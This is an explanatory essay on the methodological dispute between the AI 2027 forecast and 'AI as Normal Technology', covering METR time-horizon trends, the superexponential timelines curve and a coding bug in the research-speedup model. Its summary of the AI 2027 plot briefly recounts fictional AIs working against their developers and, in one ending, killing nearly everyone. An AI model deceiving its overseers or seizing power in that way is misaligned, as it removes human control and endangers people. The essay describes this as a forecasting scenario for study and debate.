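# The methodological debate between the AI 2027 forecasters and the authors of "AI as Normal Technology"

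## The two documents and the sequence of replies

In April 2025, two teams of researchers published long, opposing accounts of where artificial intelligence is heading. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* is a month-by-month scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and outdo the best humans at every cognitive task by that December. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI to transform the economy over decades, more as electricity did.

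The two documents came out about two weeks apart by coincidence. Narayanan and Kapoor explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that a symposium at the institute determined their publication date. Journalists paired the documents anyway, as in Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025), which appeared on 3 June. Over the rest of the year, the two teams debated in public, answered each other in writing and signed a joint statement. An outside critic who writes as titotal also criticized in detail the statistical model behind the date 2027. Much of the disagreement was about method, including what evidence can support a forecast about a technology with no close precedent and whether detailed forecasts of that kind are worth making.

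### AI 2027

The AI Futures Project is a small research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. In 2021 he wrote an earlier scenario, "What 2026 looks like". Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call its technical predictions eerily accurate, but say its social predictions mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which Kokotajlo has conceded. His co-authors on AI 2027 were Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong competitive record; Thomas Larsen, who founded the Center for AI Policy; Romeo Dean, a computer science student at Harvard; and the blogger Scott Alexander. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an interview for the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026), Lifland said that Kokotajlo supplied the overall vision, Lifland himself specialised in the timing forecasts late in the project, Dean handled computing power and security, and Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them readable.

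The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which focuses on using AI to speed up its own research. AI 2027 measures the speedup with an "AI R&D progress multiplier", which is how many times faster research on algorithms goes with AI help than without it. In early 2026 the multiplier is 1.5, so a week of research with AI makes as much progress as a week and a half without it. By January 2027 it is 3. In March 2027 OpenBrain has a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. The company runs 200,000 copies of it, but the multiplier rises only to 4, because experiments still need time on scarce chips and extra coding labour brings diminishing returns. The multiplier reaches 10 in June and about 50 in September, by which time the AI is better than any human at every part of AI research. Superintelligence,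 meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, arrives in December.

People in the field call this loop, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, recursive self-improvement, and the rest of the plot depends on it. China steals the weights of one model (the numbers that make up a trained AI), which tightens the race. Researchers at OpenBrain then find signs that a later model is working against them, and a committee of company and government people has to choose whether to keep racing or slow down. In the first ending they race, and in 2030 the AIs kill nearly everyone, while in the second they slow down and humans keep control. The authors recommend neither ending, and Lifland told Filan that they tried and failed to write a realistic good ending that did not depend on solving the problem in a few months.

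The AI 2027 story has five research supplements, on computing power, timelines, takeoff, AI goals and security. The timelines forecast estimates when the superhuman coder arrives, and the takeoff forecast estimates how quickly AI improves from there to superintelligence. Roughly speaking, the authors ran the computing power model first and wrote the story around its output. The timelines and takeoff forecasts came later, when moving the plot to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting. The takeoff work did shape the spacing of the milestones, but otherwise, Lifland said, those two forecasts mainly explained the team's reasoning. An error in the timelines model therefore weakens the published argument for 2027, but it does not show that the authors got their date from that error.

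In a note of 22 November 2025, the AI Futures Project stated that 2027 had been its modal year when AI 2027 was published, and that its medians were somewhat later. The mode is the most likely year, while the median is the date by which a forecaster thinks the event has a 50% chance of having happened. For example, a forecaster might give 10% to all the time before 2027, 20% to 2027, 10% each to 2028 and 2029, and spread the remaining 50% thinly over the following decades. Their mode would be 2027 and their median would be the end of 2029.

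The note slightly simplifies the history. According to Lifland, the scenario's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing, but that median had moved later by the time they published. Lifland's own median for the superhuman coder was 2030. The scenario does use the word "median", but to describe the pace of progress. The authors estimated that going from AI that can mostly do a research engineer's job to AI that beats all humans at everything would take about a year, and they thought it could plausibly go up to five times slower or faster.

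AI 2027 describes the future in specific detail, though Lifland accepts that any particular detail is probably wrong. For instance, the team chose one specific set of goals for its fictional AIs while giving that outcome a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%. AI 2027 compares the exercise to the American military's war games over Taiwan, which nobody expects to match the real war. Writing everything down exposes questions that a vague account hides, and it lets others check the result later. The team also considered the forecast through 2026 much better grounded than the rest, since up to that point they were mostly extending existing trends.

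### Time horizons

The most important of those trends comes from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do. In a March 2025 paper, METR proposed measuring AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, defined as the time a skilled human needs to do them. This measure, called a time horizon, is always stated for a particular success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

An AI with an 80% time horizon of one hour succeeds at roughly four in five tasks, across a variety of tasks that each take a human about an hour. The AI may well finish them in minutes. Its 50% horizon is longer because it needs to succeed less often, so a horizon means very little without its success rate.

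METR found that the horizon had been growing exponentially. The AI Futures Project summarised the finding as a doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and about every four months from 2024 onward. The timelines model started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in early 2025. Over two years, doubling every four months would raise that to 16 hours, or two working days, while doubling every seven months would raise it to under three hours. AI 2027, however, has AIs succeeding by March 2027 at software tasks that would take a skilled human years, which requires the doublings to come faster and faster. AI 2027 states this assumption ("if the trend continues to speed up"), and it drew the heaviest criticism of the timelines model.

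The measure has two limits that affect anything based on it. METR's human testers were not top experts and did not know the tasks beforehand, so the same AI would have a much shorter horizon if compared with experts already familiar with the work. It is also far from clear how long a horizon on METR's tasks would indicate a superhuman coder. Lifland put the threshold at 10 years, while his fellow forecaster Nikola Jurkovic put it at a month and a half.

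### AI as Normal Technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are computer scientists at Princeton who had earlier written *AI Snake Oil*, a book about exaggerated claims for AI. Their thesis is a description of present AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat the technology, all at once. The prediction rests on a distinction between making AI more capable and getting the world to change because of it. In the essay they separate invention (new methods), innovation (products that use the methods), adoption (someone's decision to use a product) and diffusion (the wider process by which use spreads, which may need new kinds of organisation, new laws and new habits). Later they arranged this into four stages. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, gives each stage an example, a way of measuring it and its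 own speed limits:

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding around popular ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Uplift studies, which test whether professionals do better with the tool | The gap between what AI can do and what it does reliably |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves, safety |
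| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

Narayanan and Kapoor's model case is the electrification of factories. Electricity barely raised measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners gained little from simply installing electric power until they redesigned their buildings around the production line and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers, which they could learn to do only by trying. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to develop through the same slow process, in which use teaches developers what to build next. The game-playing program AlphaZero completed its cycle of playing, collecting data and improving in hours, but the equivalent cycle for self-driving cars took more than two decades because nobody could safely put large numbers of half-trained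 cars on the road.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from this that AI's benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy it, and much less when a laboratory develops it. Most of their argument rests on this claim. If they are right, the speed of progress in methods does not directly determine how fast the world changes, and societies have many points at which to intervene. They maintain this even if progress in methods "can be arbitrarily sped up". In their terms, deployment is only an early step. A company can release a new capability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but we would still know little about how many of them use it, for how long, or for what.

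The word "normal" has caused Narayanan and Kapoor trouble, and they spent much of the September guide clarifying it. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word does not mean mundane. Nor does it mean that AI's effects are predictable, and they concede that chatbot companionship and its harms surprised most observers. Their thesis also does not assume that AI capabilities will stop improving. When disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 brought them new readers, they told those readers they had probably misunderstood the thesis. They write that in an ideal world the title would have been simply "AI as Technology".

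In the same guide they call the core thesis "almost tautological" and a very weak claim, because anyone who shares their picture of a long causal chain from capability to impact already accepts it. This seems too modest, since in the essay they also call superintelligence, as people usually conceive it, incoherent, and predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting elections. Someone could accept the causal chain and reject both of these claims. They could also think, more or less as the AI 2027 forecasters do, that an AI company will run through the chain in months because it is its own first customer and has few regulators in the way.

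Narayanan and Kapoor set out to describe what they see as the median outcome, without assigning probabilities. AI 2027 depicts a scenario near its authors' mode, the outcome they considered most likely, and attaches probabilities. When the AI 2027 team asks what the world will look like in 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that it will look pretty much like 2025. When pressed about 2035 or 2045, they decline to give a scenario because they think scenario forecasting is meaningful only within the other side's worldview.

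### Who answered whom, and when

- Early April 2025: the AI Futures Project publishes AI 2027.
- 15 April 2025: Narayanan and Kapoor publish "AI as Normal Technology".
- Between then and the summer: three debates, in which Kokotajlo faces Kapoor, Kokotajlo faces Narayanan, and Lifland faces Kapoor.
- 19 June 2025: titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, attacks the timelines forecast. Its authors first respond in a comment.
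- Summer 2025: the team replies to Narayanan and Kapoor in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, disputing six of their theses. The writing began in July, two days after an update led Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to call itself "MechaHitler".
- 9 September 2025: Narayanan and Kapoor post their guide in their newsletter, by then also called *AI as Normal Technology*. They treat the summer reply as Alexander's work and decline to answer it point by point, on the ground that he had mostly talked past them.
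- 12 November 2025: Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, set out what the two sides agree on. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen sign for AI 2027.
- December 2025: Lifland and Kokotajlo publish their long answer to the June critique, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*.

The critique of the timelines model was written by titotal, not by Narayanan and Kapoor. titotal is a computational physicist who claims some familiarity with AI but no expertise in it, and who at first planned to ignore AI 2027 and wait for its predictions to fail. The scenario kept spreading, so titotal read the model's roughly 300 lines of code instead. The critique covers only the timelines forecast, not the takeoff forecast, the politics or the endings. Lifland checked it for factual errors before it was published. Zvi, who analysed it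 at length in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, began by saying that everyone agreed on its high quality.

Narayanan and Kapoor compare their views directly with AI 2027 in their September guide, but they do not discuss the timelines model or mention titotal. Their argument gives them little reason to. titotal objects that the model's equations lack justification and that nobody had tested them properly against the past. A better model could in principle meet that objection, but it would not persuade Narayanan and Kapoor, who write that a breakthrough announced tomorrow should not make readers more sceptical of their thesis.

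## The faster-than-exponential curve in the timelines model

The AI 2027 forecasters estimated the arrival of the superhuman coder in two ways. The simpler method, which they call time horizon extension, continues METR's trend until AIs can handle tasks long enough to count as a superhuman coder's work. titotal's objections and Lifland's reply both concentrated on this method. The forecasters preferred a more complicated method, but it uses the same trend for part of the forecast, so objections to the curve also apply to it, though less strongly.

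### How the method works

The program behind the forecast simulates the future many times with different settings. Each simulation starts from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, which was METR's figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released by Anthropic in February 2025. The program then draws a random doubling time, usually near 4.5 months, with an 80% chance of falling between 2.5 and 9 months. It also draws a threshold for the superhuman coder, based on either Lifland's estimate of 10 years or Jurkovic's estimate of a month and a half.

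Next the program picks a growth curve. Lifland gave a 45% chance to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, about the same chance to ordinary exponential growth, and the remaining 10% to growth that slows down. The program calculates when the horizon reaches the threshold and adds a few months for the AI to become fast and cheap. Finally, it shortens the total time to account for AI's help with AI research.

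That final step applies to every simulation, so even the "exponential" ones grow faster than exponentially in calendar time. The 10% rule is applied in addition to that step, and it implies that horizons would grow faster than exponentially even if AI never helped researchers. In the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, Lifland states this claim in terms of effective compute, which is the computing power needed to train an equally good AI with the methods of some fixed date. Effective compute has recently grown at a fairly steady exponential rate, so calendar months can stand in for it until AI starts speeding up the research.

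### The equation

The forecasters stated the 10% rule in a sentence and gave no equation, so titotal derived one in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. Let H0 be the starting horizon, T0 the first doubling time, and a the fraction by which each doubling time shrinks. With T0 = 4.5 months and a = 0.1, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second about 4.1 and the third about 3.6. The time t needed for n doublings is the sum of a geometric series:

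t = T0 × [1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + … + (1 − a)^(n − 1)] = T0 × [1 − (1 − a)^n] / a

Rearranging gives (1 − a)^n = 1 − at/T0, and taking logarithms of both sides gives the number of doublings after time t:

n = ln(1 − at/T0) / ln(1 − a)

After n doublings the horizon is H0 × 2^n, so:

H(t) = H0 × (1 − at/T0)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − a))

With a = 0.1, the exponent is about −6.6. Because it is negative, the horizon grows without limit as the bracket shrinks towards zero. The bracket reaches zero at t = T0/a, which is 45 months, or around the start of 2029 if t is counted from April 2025. Infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months because each takes 10% less time than the one before, and 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … adds up to 10.

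Before any research speedup, the curve compares with a plain exponential as follows:

| Months from start | 80% horizon if each doubling takes 10% less time | 80% horizon if every doubling takes 4.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 12 | 1.9 hours | 1.6 hours |
| 24 | 38 hours | 10 hours |
| 36 | 9,900 hours | 64 hours |
| 44 | 19 billion hours | 220 hours |
| 45 | infinite | 256 hours |

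The exponential and faster-than-exponential curves are hard to tell apart for the first year, but by the end of the third they differ by a factor of about 150. After 45 months, the faster-than-exponential formula stops giving real numbers. titotal used it to calculate the time horizon in 2030 and got a negative, partly imaginary answer.

titotal does not think this alone disqualifies the curve. Plenty of useful approximations break down if you push them far enough, and the program stops at the threshold anyway. But the shape also has a large effect before that point. Counting a working year as 2,000 hours, Jurkovic's threshold is about 250 hours and Lifland's is 20,000. The superexponential curve reaches them after 29 and 37 months, while the plain exponential takes 45 and 73. So two forecasters who disagree 80-fold about what a superhuman coder needs end up only eight months apart, provided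 they both assume the superexponential.

The value of a matters just as much. Halving it to 5% moves the infinity point from 45 months to 90, and raising it to 15% moves it to 30. The original model used exactly 10% in every superexponential simulation, and titotal found no explanation for that number. Lifland added uncertainty about a in an updated version released in June 2025. titotal also complained that the starting horizon had no uncertainty. Lifland replied that adding some would make little difference. He was right, but the reason was one of the things that bothered titotal most.

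### The 15-nanosecond test

H0 does not appear in the expression T0/a, so the curve reaches infinity on the same date whatever the starting horizon. A Reddit user called mambo-12345 tested this by changing the starting horizon in the program from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, 60 billion times shorter. The most likely arrival date for the superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026. The median was 2035, presumably because the plain exponential simulations needed 36 extra doublings. The extra doublings add little time in the superexponential simulations. By titotal's equation, they delay Lifland's 10-year threshold from 37 months to just under 45.

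Lifland replies that the test lowers the starting horizon but should also lengthen the starting doubling time. If doublings get easier as AIs become more capable, then the doubling time depends on the horizon, not the calendar date. An AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would be much further back on the curve, where doublings are slow. He would therefore shift the whole curve later, so that the doubling time is still 4.5 months when the horizon reaches 15 minutes.

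If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, going back 36 doublings gives a first doubling time of about 16 years. From that point the curve takes more than 160 years to reach infinity, so a forecast starting there would not predict a superhuman coder for 2026.

The reply still leaves the forecast dependent on T0, the current doubling time. A forecaster can find out where we are on the curve only by measuring T0, and with a = 0.1 the curve reaches infinity after ten times that measurement. If T0 is 7 months, METR's longer-run estimate, rather than 4.5, infinity moves from 45 months away to 70. titotal had objected that the forecasters took T0 from a recent burst of progress, which could have been noise or temporary, instead of using the long-term rate. By December 2025, Lifland's own median for the doubling time had risen to between 5.5 and 6 months.

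titotal later raised a different problem, about the top of the curve. With the median settings, AIs go from an 80% horizon of 1,000 work-years to one of 10,000 in about five weeks. What could cause that? Companies would not have much more data, computing power or staff after five weeks, and the model counts AI's own contribution to research separately. An AI working 30 times faster than a person would need 33 years just to finish one of the thousand-year tasks. A person on a very long project can pick up new skills along the way, but titotal thought the equivalent for an AI would be a newly trained model, which takes longer than a few weeks to build.

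The program stops at the superhuman coder, before it gets that far. But by the time the horizon reaches 10 years, the doubling time has already fallen to about 25 days, so Lifland needs to explain why progress would be that fast.

### The case for acceleration

The forecasters' original write-up gave four arguments for superexponential growth, two of which turned out to be weak. One, in a footnote, was that AI companies had been releasing models sooner after training them. GPT-4 was reportedly released seven months after training, and Grok 3 after only one. titotal pointed out that this implies the opposite, because if the older models existed long before their release, progress from old to new models took longer than the release dates suggest. Lifland agreed and dropped the argument.

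The other was METR's finding that horizons had been doubling faster since 2024. Either a continuing acceleration or a single switch to a faster exponential would produce that pattern. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025), the METR paper that introduced the time horizon, suggested that training models to act as agents might have given a one-time boost. Lifland accepts that the speedup is not strong evidence and relies on the remaining two arguments, which are conceptual.

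If an AI can do every task that human experts can do, whatever its length, at least 80% of the time, its 80% horizon is infinite by definition. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so if anyone ever builds such an AI, horizons must have grown faster than exponentially at some point. Kwa and colleagues made this argument in their paper, and Lifland roughly agrees.

titotal took an infinite horizon to mean a task that a human could finish only with infinite time, and did not see why any AI should get there. Lifland means something less demanding. The AI has to keep up with people at every length of task that people can manage, as quickly as they do and with a proportionate share of computing power. Some tasks could still be too hard for it.

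Even on this definition, an AI that beats people at long projects might not have an infinite horizon. The horizon would be infinite if the AI's success rate rose with the length of the task, since it gets more time and computing power for longer ones, or if the rate fell but levelled off above 80%. The horizon would be finite if the rate dropped below 80% at some enormous length, which Lifland considers less likely but does not rule out. To support his view, he imagines human coders sped up 100 times, who could make 100 attempts in the time allowed for one. If each attempt had a 2% chance of success and the coders could recognise a success, they would succeed about 87% of the time (1 − 0.98^100). This assumes that the attempts are independent, but the same people trying the same ten-year project repeatedly might well keep failing for the same reason.

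A horizon defined by comparison with people also depends a lot on which people are chosen. The essay *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* compares Claude Opus 4.5 directly with METR's human testers and gets the horizon in its title, which is more than 800,000 years. If properly motivated humans would do about twice as well on METR's longest tasks, the same method gives 35.9 minutes.

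Even if Lifland were right about all of this, I would still have my main reservation about the infinity argument, because an infinite endpoint implies very little about the path to it.

Horizons could grow exponentially until shortly before the end and then rise abruptly. Lifland concedes that this is conceivable and says only that he does not expect it. So the argument supports some acceleration at some point, but not the specific choice of 10% per doubling or a start in 2025.

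Lifland's other argument is that long tasks draw on the same few skills, such as planning, breaking a problem into parts and noticing mistakes, so an AI that improves at those skills improves at all long tasks at once. Short tasks draw on scattered pieces of specialist knowledge, and getting better at one may not help much with the next. Going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks should therefore take less extra training than going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks.

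titotal suspects that the reverse holds for language models, because they learn from examples and there are far more examples of short tasks. An amateur can get through a week-long job by following tutorials and copying code, while a year-long job needs someone with years of experience.

Neither of them had measurements, but Lifland checked the curve against his own intuitions. He estimated how hard various jumps in task length would be before looking at what his estimates implied. Comparing the jump from one to four hours with the jump from one to four weeks implied that each doubling takes about 7% less effort than the last. Comparing weeks with years implied about 30%. He therefore thinks the model's curve accelerates too much at short task lengths relative to long ones, and he expects substantial acceleration to begin only when task lengths reach weeks or months. He still kept the simple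 formula for his next model, with a median reduction of 8% per doubling, because he had not found a better curve that was as simple and 30% fitted the past badly.

The June 2025 update already allowed for a late start, giving roughly a 90% chance that growth would eventually become superexponential, often after a stretch of ordinary exponential growth. titotal could not see why a trend would switch to this particular curve partway along. A late start also makes the claim harder to test, because the model then predicts ordinary exponential growth until the horizon reaches several days. In December Lifland wrote that the team's thinking had been underdeveloped when they published, and that they should have given superexponential growth more than the original 45% probability.

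In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (October 2026), Fithian reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that it barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes and rises at a nearly constant rate elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps. The easier doublings are at the short end, where Lifland's argument would not put them. The 80% horizon was in the middle of this easy stretch in early 2025, which may have made the trend look as if it were accelerating. Above 30 minutes, Fithian found no sign that doublings get easier, at least up to the lengths that METR tests.

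### Six curves through the same points

METR's original data had only 11 points, and titotal showed how little they constrain a curve with three parameters. Fitting the superexponential formula to them gives H0 = 9.5 minutes, T0 = 4.6 months and a = 8.4%. titotal also fitted a different accelerating curve, called "quadexp", in which the number of doublings after t years is 2.17t + 0.1t². The two curves fit the past data about equally well, but by 2030 the superexponential has gone to infinity, while quadexp gives a horizon of a few months.

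titotal then drew six curves, each with a plausible story about which data points matter, and endorsed none of them:

| Story | Reaches Jurkovic's threshold | Reaches Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time, starting from the 2024–2025 pace | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| The AI 2027 superexponential with research speedups, using Jurkovic's settings | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
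| The 2024–2025 pace is a new, faster exponential | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Quadexp | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Progress levels off at a horizon of 10 hours | Never | Never |

Lifland liked this part of the critique and wrote that it would have fit on his team's own blog. titotal thinks that a forecaster who picks a narrow range of possibilities needs evidence that it is the right one, and that AI 2027 lacked it. But Lifland thinks it is worth writing down a specific guess even when the data allow many others.

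The two fastest of the six curves have since failed. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models had reached a 50% horizon of 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks. Their 80% horizon must be shorter, so it was far below Jurkovic's 250 hours. On both curves, models would have passed 250 hours by the middle of the year. Jurkovic contributed to METR's report.

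### METR's measurements since 2025

The doubling time got shorter during 2025. That August, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated it at 185 days for 2024 and 135 days (about four and a half months) for 2025 so far. METR revised its set of tasks in January 2026, and based on the new results, the essay *METR Time Horizons* put growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, up from threefold a year before 2024. Kinniment and colleagues reported the same doubling time in November.

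On the AI 2027 curve, the doubling time would have dropped from about 3.5 months to 2.5 between those two estimates. Instead it stayed the same, which is weak evidence for a faster exponential. The evidence is weak because METR fits its trend to models released over a long period, which would make any continuing acceleration harder to see, and because METR changed its tasks between the estimates. The figures show no sign yet of the slowdown that *METR Time Horizons* predicted for 2026 or 2027.

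The other check compares the model's forecasts of 80% horizons with measured 80% horizons. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, listed METR's 80% figures in August 2025 as 25 minutes for the newly released GPT-5 and 20 minutes for the previous best models. Starting from 15 minutes in April, the superexponential and the plain exponential both give 29 minutes for that date. GPT-5's result is slightly below that and does not favor either curve. One reader replied that 25 minutes was strong evidence against AI 2027, whose published graph showed a four-hour horizon by the end of the year. But the team had not drawn that graph from the model, and the model's equation gives only about an hour for the end of the year.

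Lifland used GPT-5 to check the doubling time too. He got about seven months counting from the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and about four months counting from 1 April, when his team published the model. The four-month figure is too low because he counted 3.2 months between 1 April and 7 August instead of 4.2. The corrected doubling time is about 5.3 months.

For November 2026 the 27-hour figure needs converting, because it is a 50% horizon. METR (2026) gives the formula:

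80% horizon = 50% horizon × (1/4)^(1/β)

Here β describes how steeply a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and METR estimates it separately for each model. The 50% horizon is four times the 80% horizon when β is 1, and ten times when β is 0.6. GPT-5's ratio was about 5.5. At ratios between four and ten, a 50% horizon of 27 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of roughly 3 to 7 hours.

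| 80% horizon, starting from 15 minutes in April 2025 | August 2025 | November 2026 | April 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | 23 minutes | 1.7 hours | 9 hours |
| Doubling every 4.5 months | 29 minutes | 5 hours | 64 hours |
| Doubling every 3.6 months | 34 minutes | 11 hours | 256 hours |
| AI 2027 superexponential, before research speedups | 29 minutes | 11 hours | 9,900 hours |
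| METR's measurements | 25 minutes | roughly 3–7 hours (converted) | |

The superexponential curve and an exponential that doubles every 3.6 months predict the same value for November 2026, so a measurement that month cannot distinguish them. They reach that value by different paths and would be 40-fold apart by April 2028. METR's figure is probably below that value and fits a steady doubling time of between four and six months.

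This counts against the AI 2027 curve with its original settings, especially since research speedups would have raised the prediction further. It does not count against superexponential growth in general. With Lifland's December 2025 medians (a first doubling of 5.5 to 6 months, and each later doubling 8% shorter than the one before), the same equation gives a horizon of 3 to 4 hours in November 2026. That matches METR's range, and the curve still goes to infinity around the first half of 2031. So the data do not yet show whether growth is a faster exponential or a superexponential.

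METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses an exponential and explains that it fitted models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. The hyperbola's worse fit does not directly refute AI 2027, even though a hyperbola also reaches infinity on a fixed date. An ordinary hyperbola has an exponent of −1, while titotal's equation has −6.6, and the larger magnitude keeps the curve close to an exponential for much longer.

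The measurements have also become noisier as the horizons have grown. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. METR then estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, up from about five for the model released two and a half months earlier. That jump looked a lot like acceleration, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecast much too conservative. But the 95% confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. By May METR was warning that its task set could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. In November it reported a horizon of 27 hours on new tasks, close to Cotra's January forecast.

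Many measurement errors would not affect the shape of the trend. If METR's estimates of human working time are all too high by the same factor, every horizon is too high by that factor and the doubling time stays the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with various assumptions about the human testers and found that doubling times moved by less than 10%, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error that grows with task length, however, would change the shape of the trend. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger testers, who finish sooner, it has understated the longest horizons, which could mask some acceleration. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and asked METR for the data.

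Horizons on METR's tasks may also overstate what AI can do in an actual laboratory. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used figures that OpenAI and Google had published about AI's performance on their internal research work. His ratios imply 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. He compares these with a METR-style horizon of 26.7 hours for September, which he reconstructed from another index. That is too high for an 80% horizon, given that METR's best result two months later was 27 hours at 50%. With the converted figure of 3 to 7 hours, the gap falls from more than 100-fold but is still between 13-fold and 45-fold.

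METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, unlike much of research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations for its November update, and its staff judged none of them useful. Kapoor welcomed the more open-ended tasks and said he was not surprised that the models fell short on them. Lifland had set his threshold as high as 10 years partly to allow for the limitations of METR's tasks.

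## Errors in the model's code and how far the forecast moved

The growth curve in the timelines model is a matter of judgement, but titotal also found a coding mistake in the simulation's last step, which shortens the forecast to account for AI's help with AI research. Fixing it pushed the model's median date for the superhuman coder back by nine months. Another critic, Peter Johnson, had already prompted changes that moved the date by about 18 months.

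### How the model speeds up research

The program first calculates how much progress is still needed to reach the superhuman coder, measured in months at the 2024 pace. The median was roughly 60 months, so without any speedup it would take about five years. The program then simulates one day at a time, calculating how much progress is made each day relative to the 2024 pace.

That depends on the AI R&D progress multiplier. With Lifland's median settings, the multiplier starts at 1.1 and reaches 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. (Jurkovic's final value was 5.5.) The multiplier applies only to algorithmic progress, which the model treats as half of AI progress. The other half, growth in computing power, continues at its old rate, so the overall pace is the average of the multiplier and 1. The first day therefore brings 1.05 days of progress at the old rate, and the last brings 4.75. Each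 day's progress raises the multiplier slightly, so the next day brings slightly more.

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal tested this step with a backcast, running the model backwards to see whether it reproduces the past. A correct model should give consistent answers whether it starts in 2022 or 2025. The backcast gave a multiplier of about 0.6 for 2022, below the floor of 1, which would mean AI tools were slowing researchers down. For earlier years, the overall pace fell towards 0.5.

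The backcast also implied that AI progress in 2025 was at least two-thirds faster than in 2022. In the write-up of the model, Jurkovic estimated that chatbots and coding assistants had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster. titotal calculated that for the same equation to give a multiplier of 1 in 2022 and 1.1 in 2025, the final multiplier would have to be about 1.17. Even a superhuman coder would then speed up progress by only about 17%.

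### The interpolation bug

titotal blamed an unjustified equation. In its reply, the AI Futures Project said that the equation in the code was not the one Lifland had meant to use. The program made the whole multiplier grow by a constant percentage per month of progress, while Lifland had wanted only the part above 1 to grow that way. If x is the fraction of the required progress completed so far, the two rules are:

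Published code: multiplier = 1.1^(1 − x) × 8.5^x

Intended method: multiplier = 1 + 0.1^(1 − x) × 7.5^x

At the halfway point, the published code takes the geometric mean of 1.1 and 8.5, which is 3.06. The intended method takes the geometric mean of 0.1 and 7.5, which is 0.87, and adds one to get 1.87. The rules agree at the start and the end but nowhere else:

| Share of required progress completed | Published code | Intended method |
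|---|---|---|
| −50% (in the past) | 0.40 | 1.01 |
| 0% | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 25% | 1.83 | 1.29 |
| 50% | 3.06 | 1.87 |
| 75% | 5.10 | 3.55 |
| 100% | 8.50 | 8.50 |

Readers can roughly check the effect on the forecast by assuming that the pace is the average of the multiplier and 1. On that assumption, 60 months of progress take about 31 months under the published rule and 39 under the intended one. This ignores the model's other adjustments, but the eight-month difference is close to the nine months the team got by rerunning the full simulation.

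Lifland wrote that the bug was simple and that he should have caught it. His best evidence that it was unintentional is that the original code stored the multipliers with 1 already subtracted, which would be odd if he had wanted to interpolate the full multiplier. The team also found a smaller error. The program applied the 1.1 multiplier on top of the 2024 pace, although AI was already speeding up research by perhaps 3% to 8% that year.

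The corrected rule cannot give a multiplier below 1. But it rests on Lifland's intuition that going from a 5% to a 10% speedup is about as hard as going from 50% to 100%. So titotal's complaint that the speedup equation had little justification still applies.

### What the fix did to the backcasts

Before looking at how the corrected rule performed, the team asked Lifland, Kokotajlo, Jurkovic and three junior researchers attached to the project to estimate how much past models had sped up AI research. They set GPT-2's multiplier at 1, and their combined estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 1.09. The corrected backcast came reasonably close to their estimates for the models in between. Nobody had measured the true values, so this shows only that the model's output is now consistent with the team's beliefs about the past.

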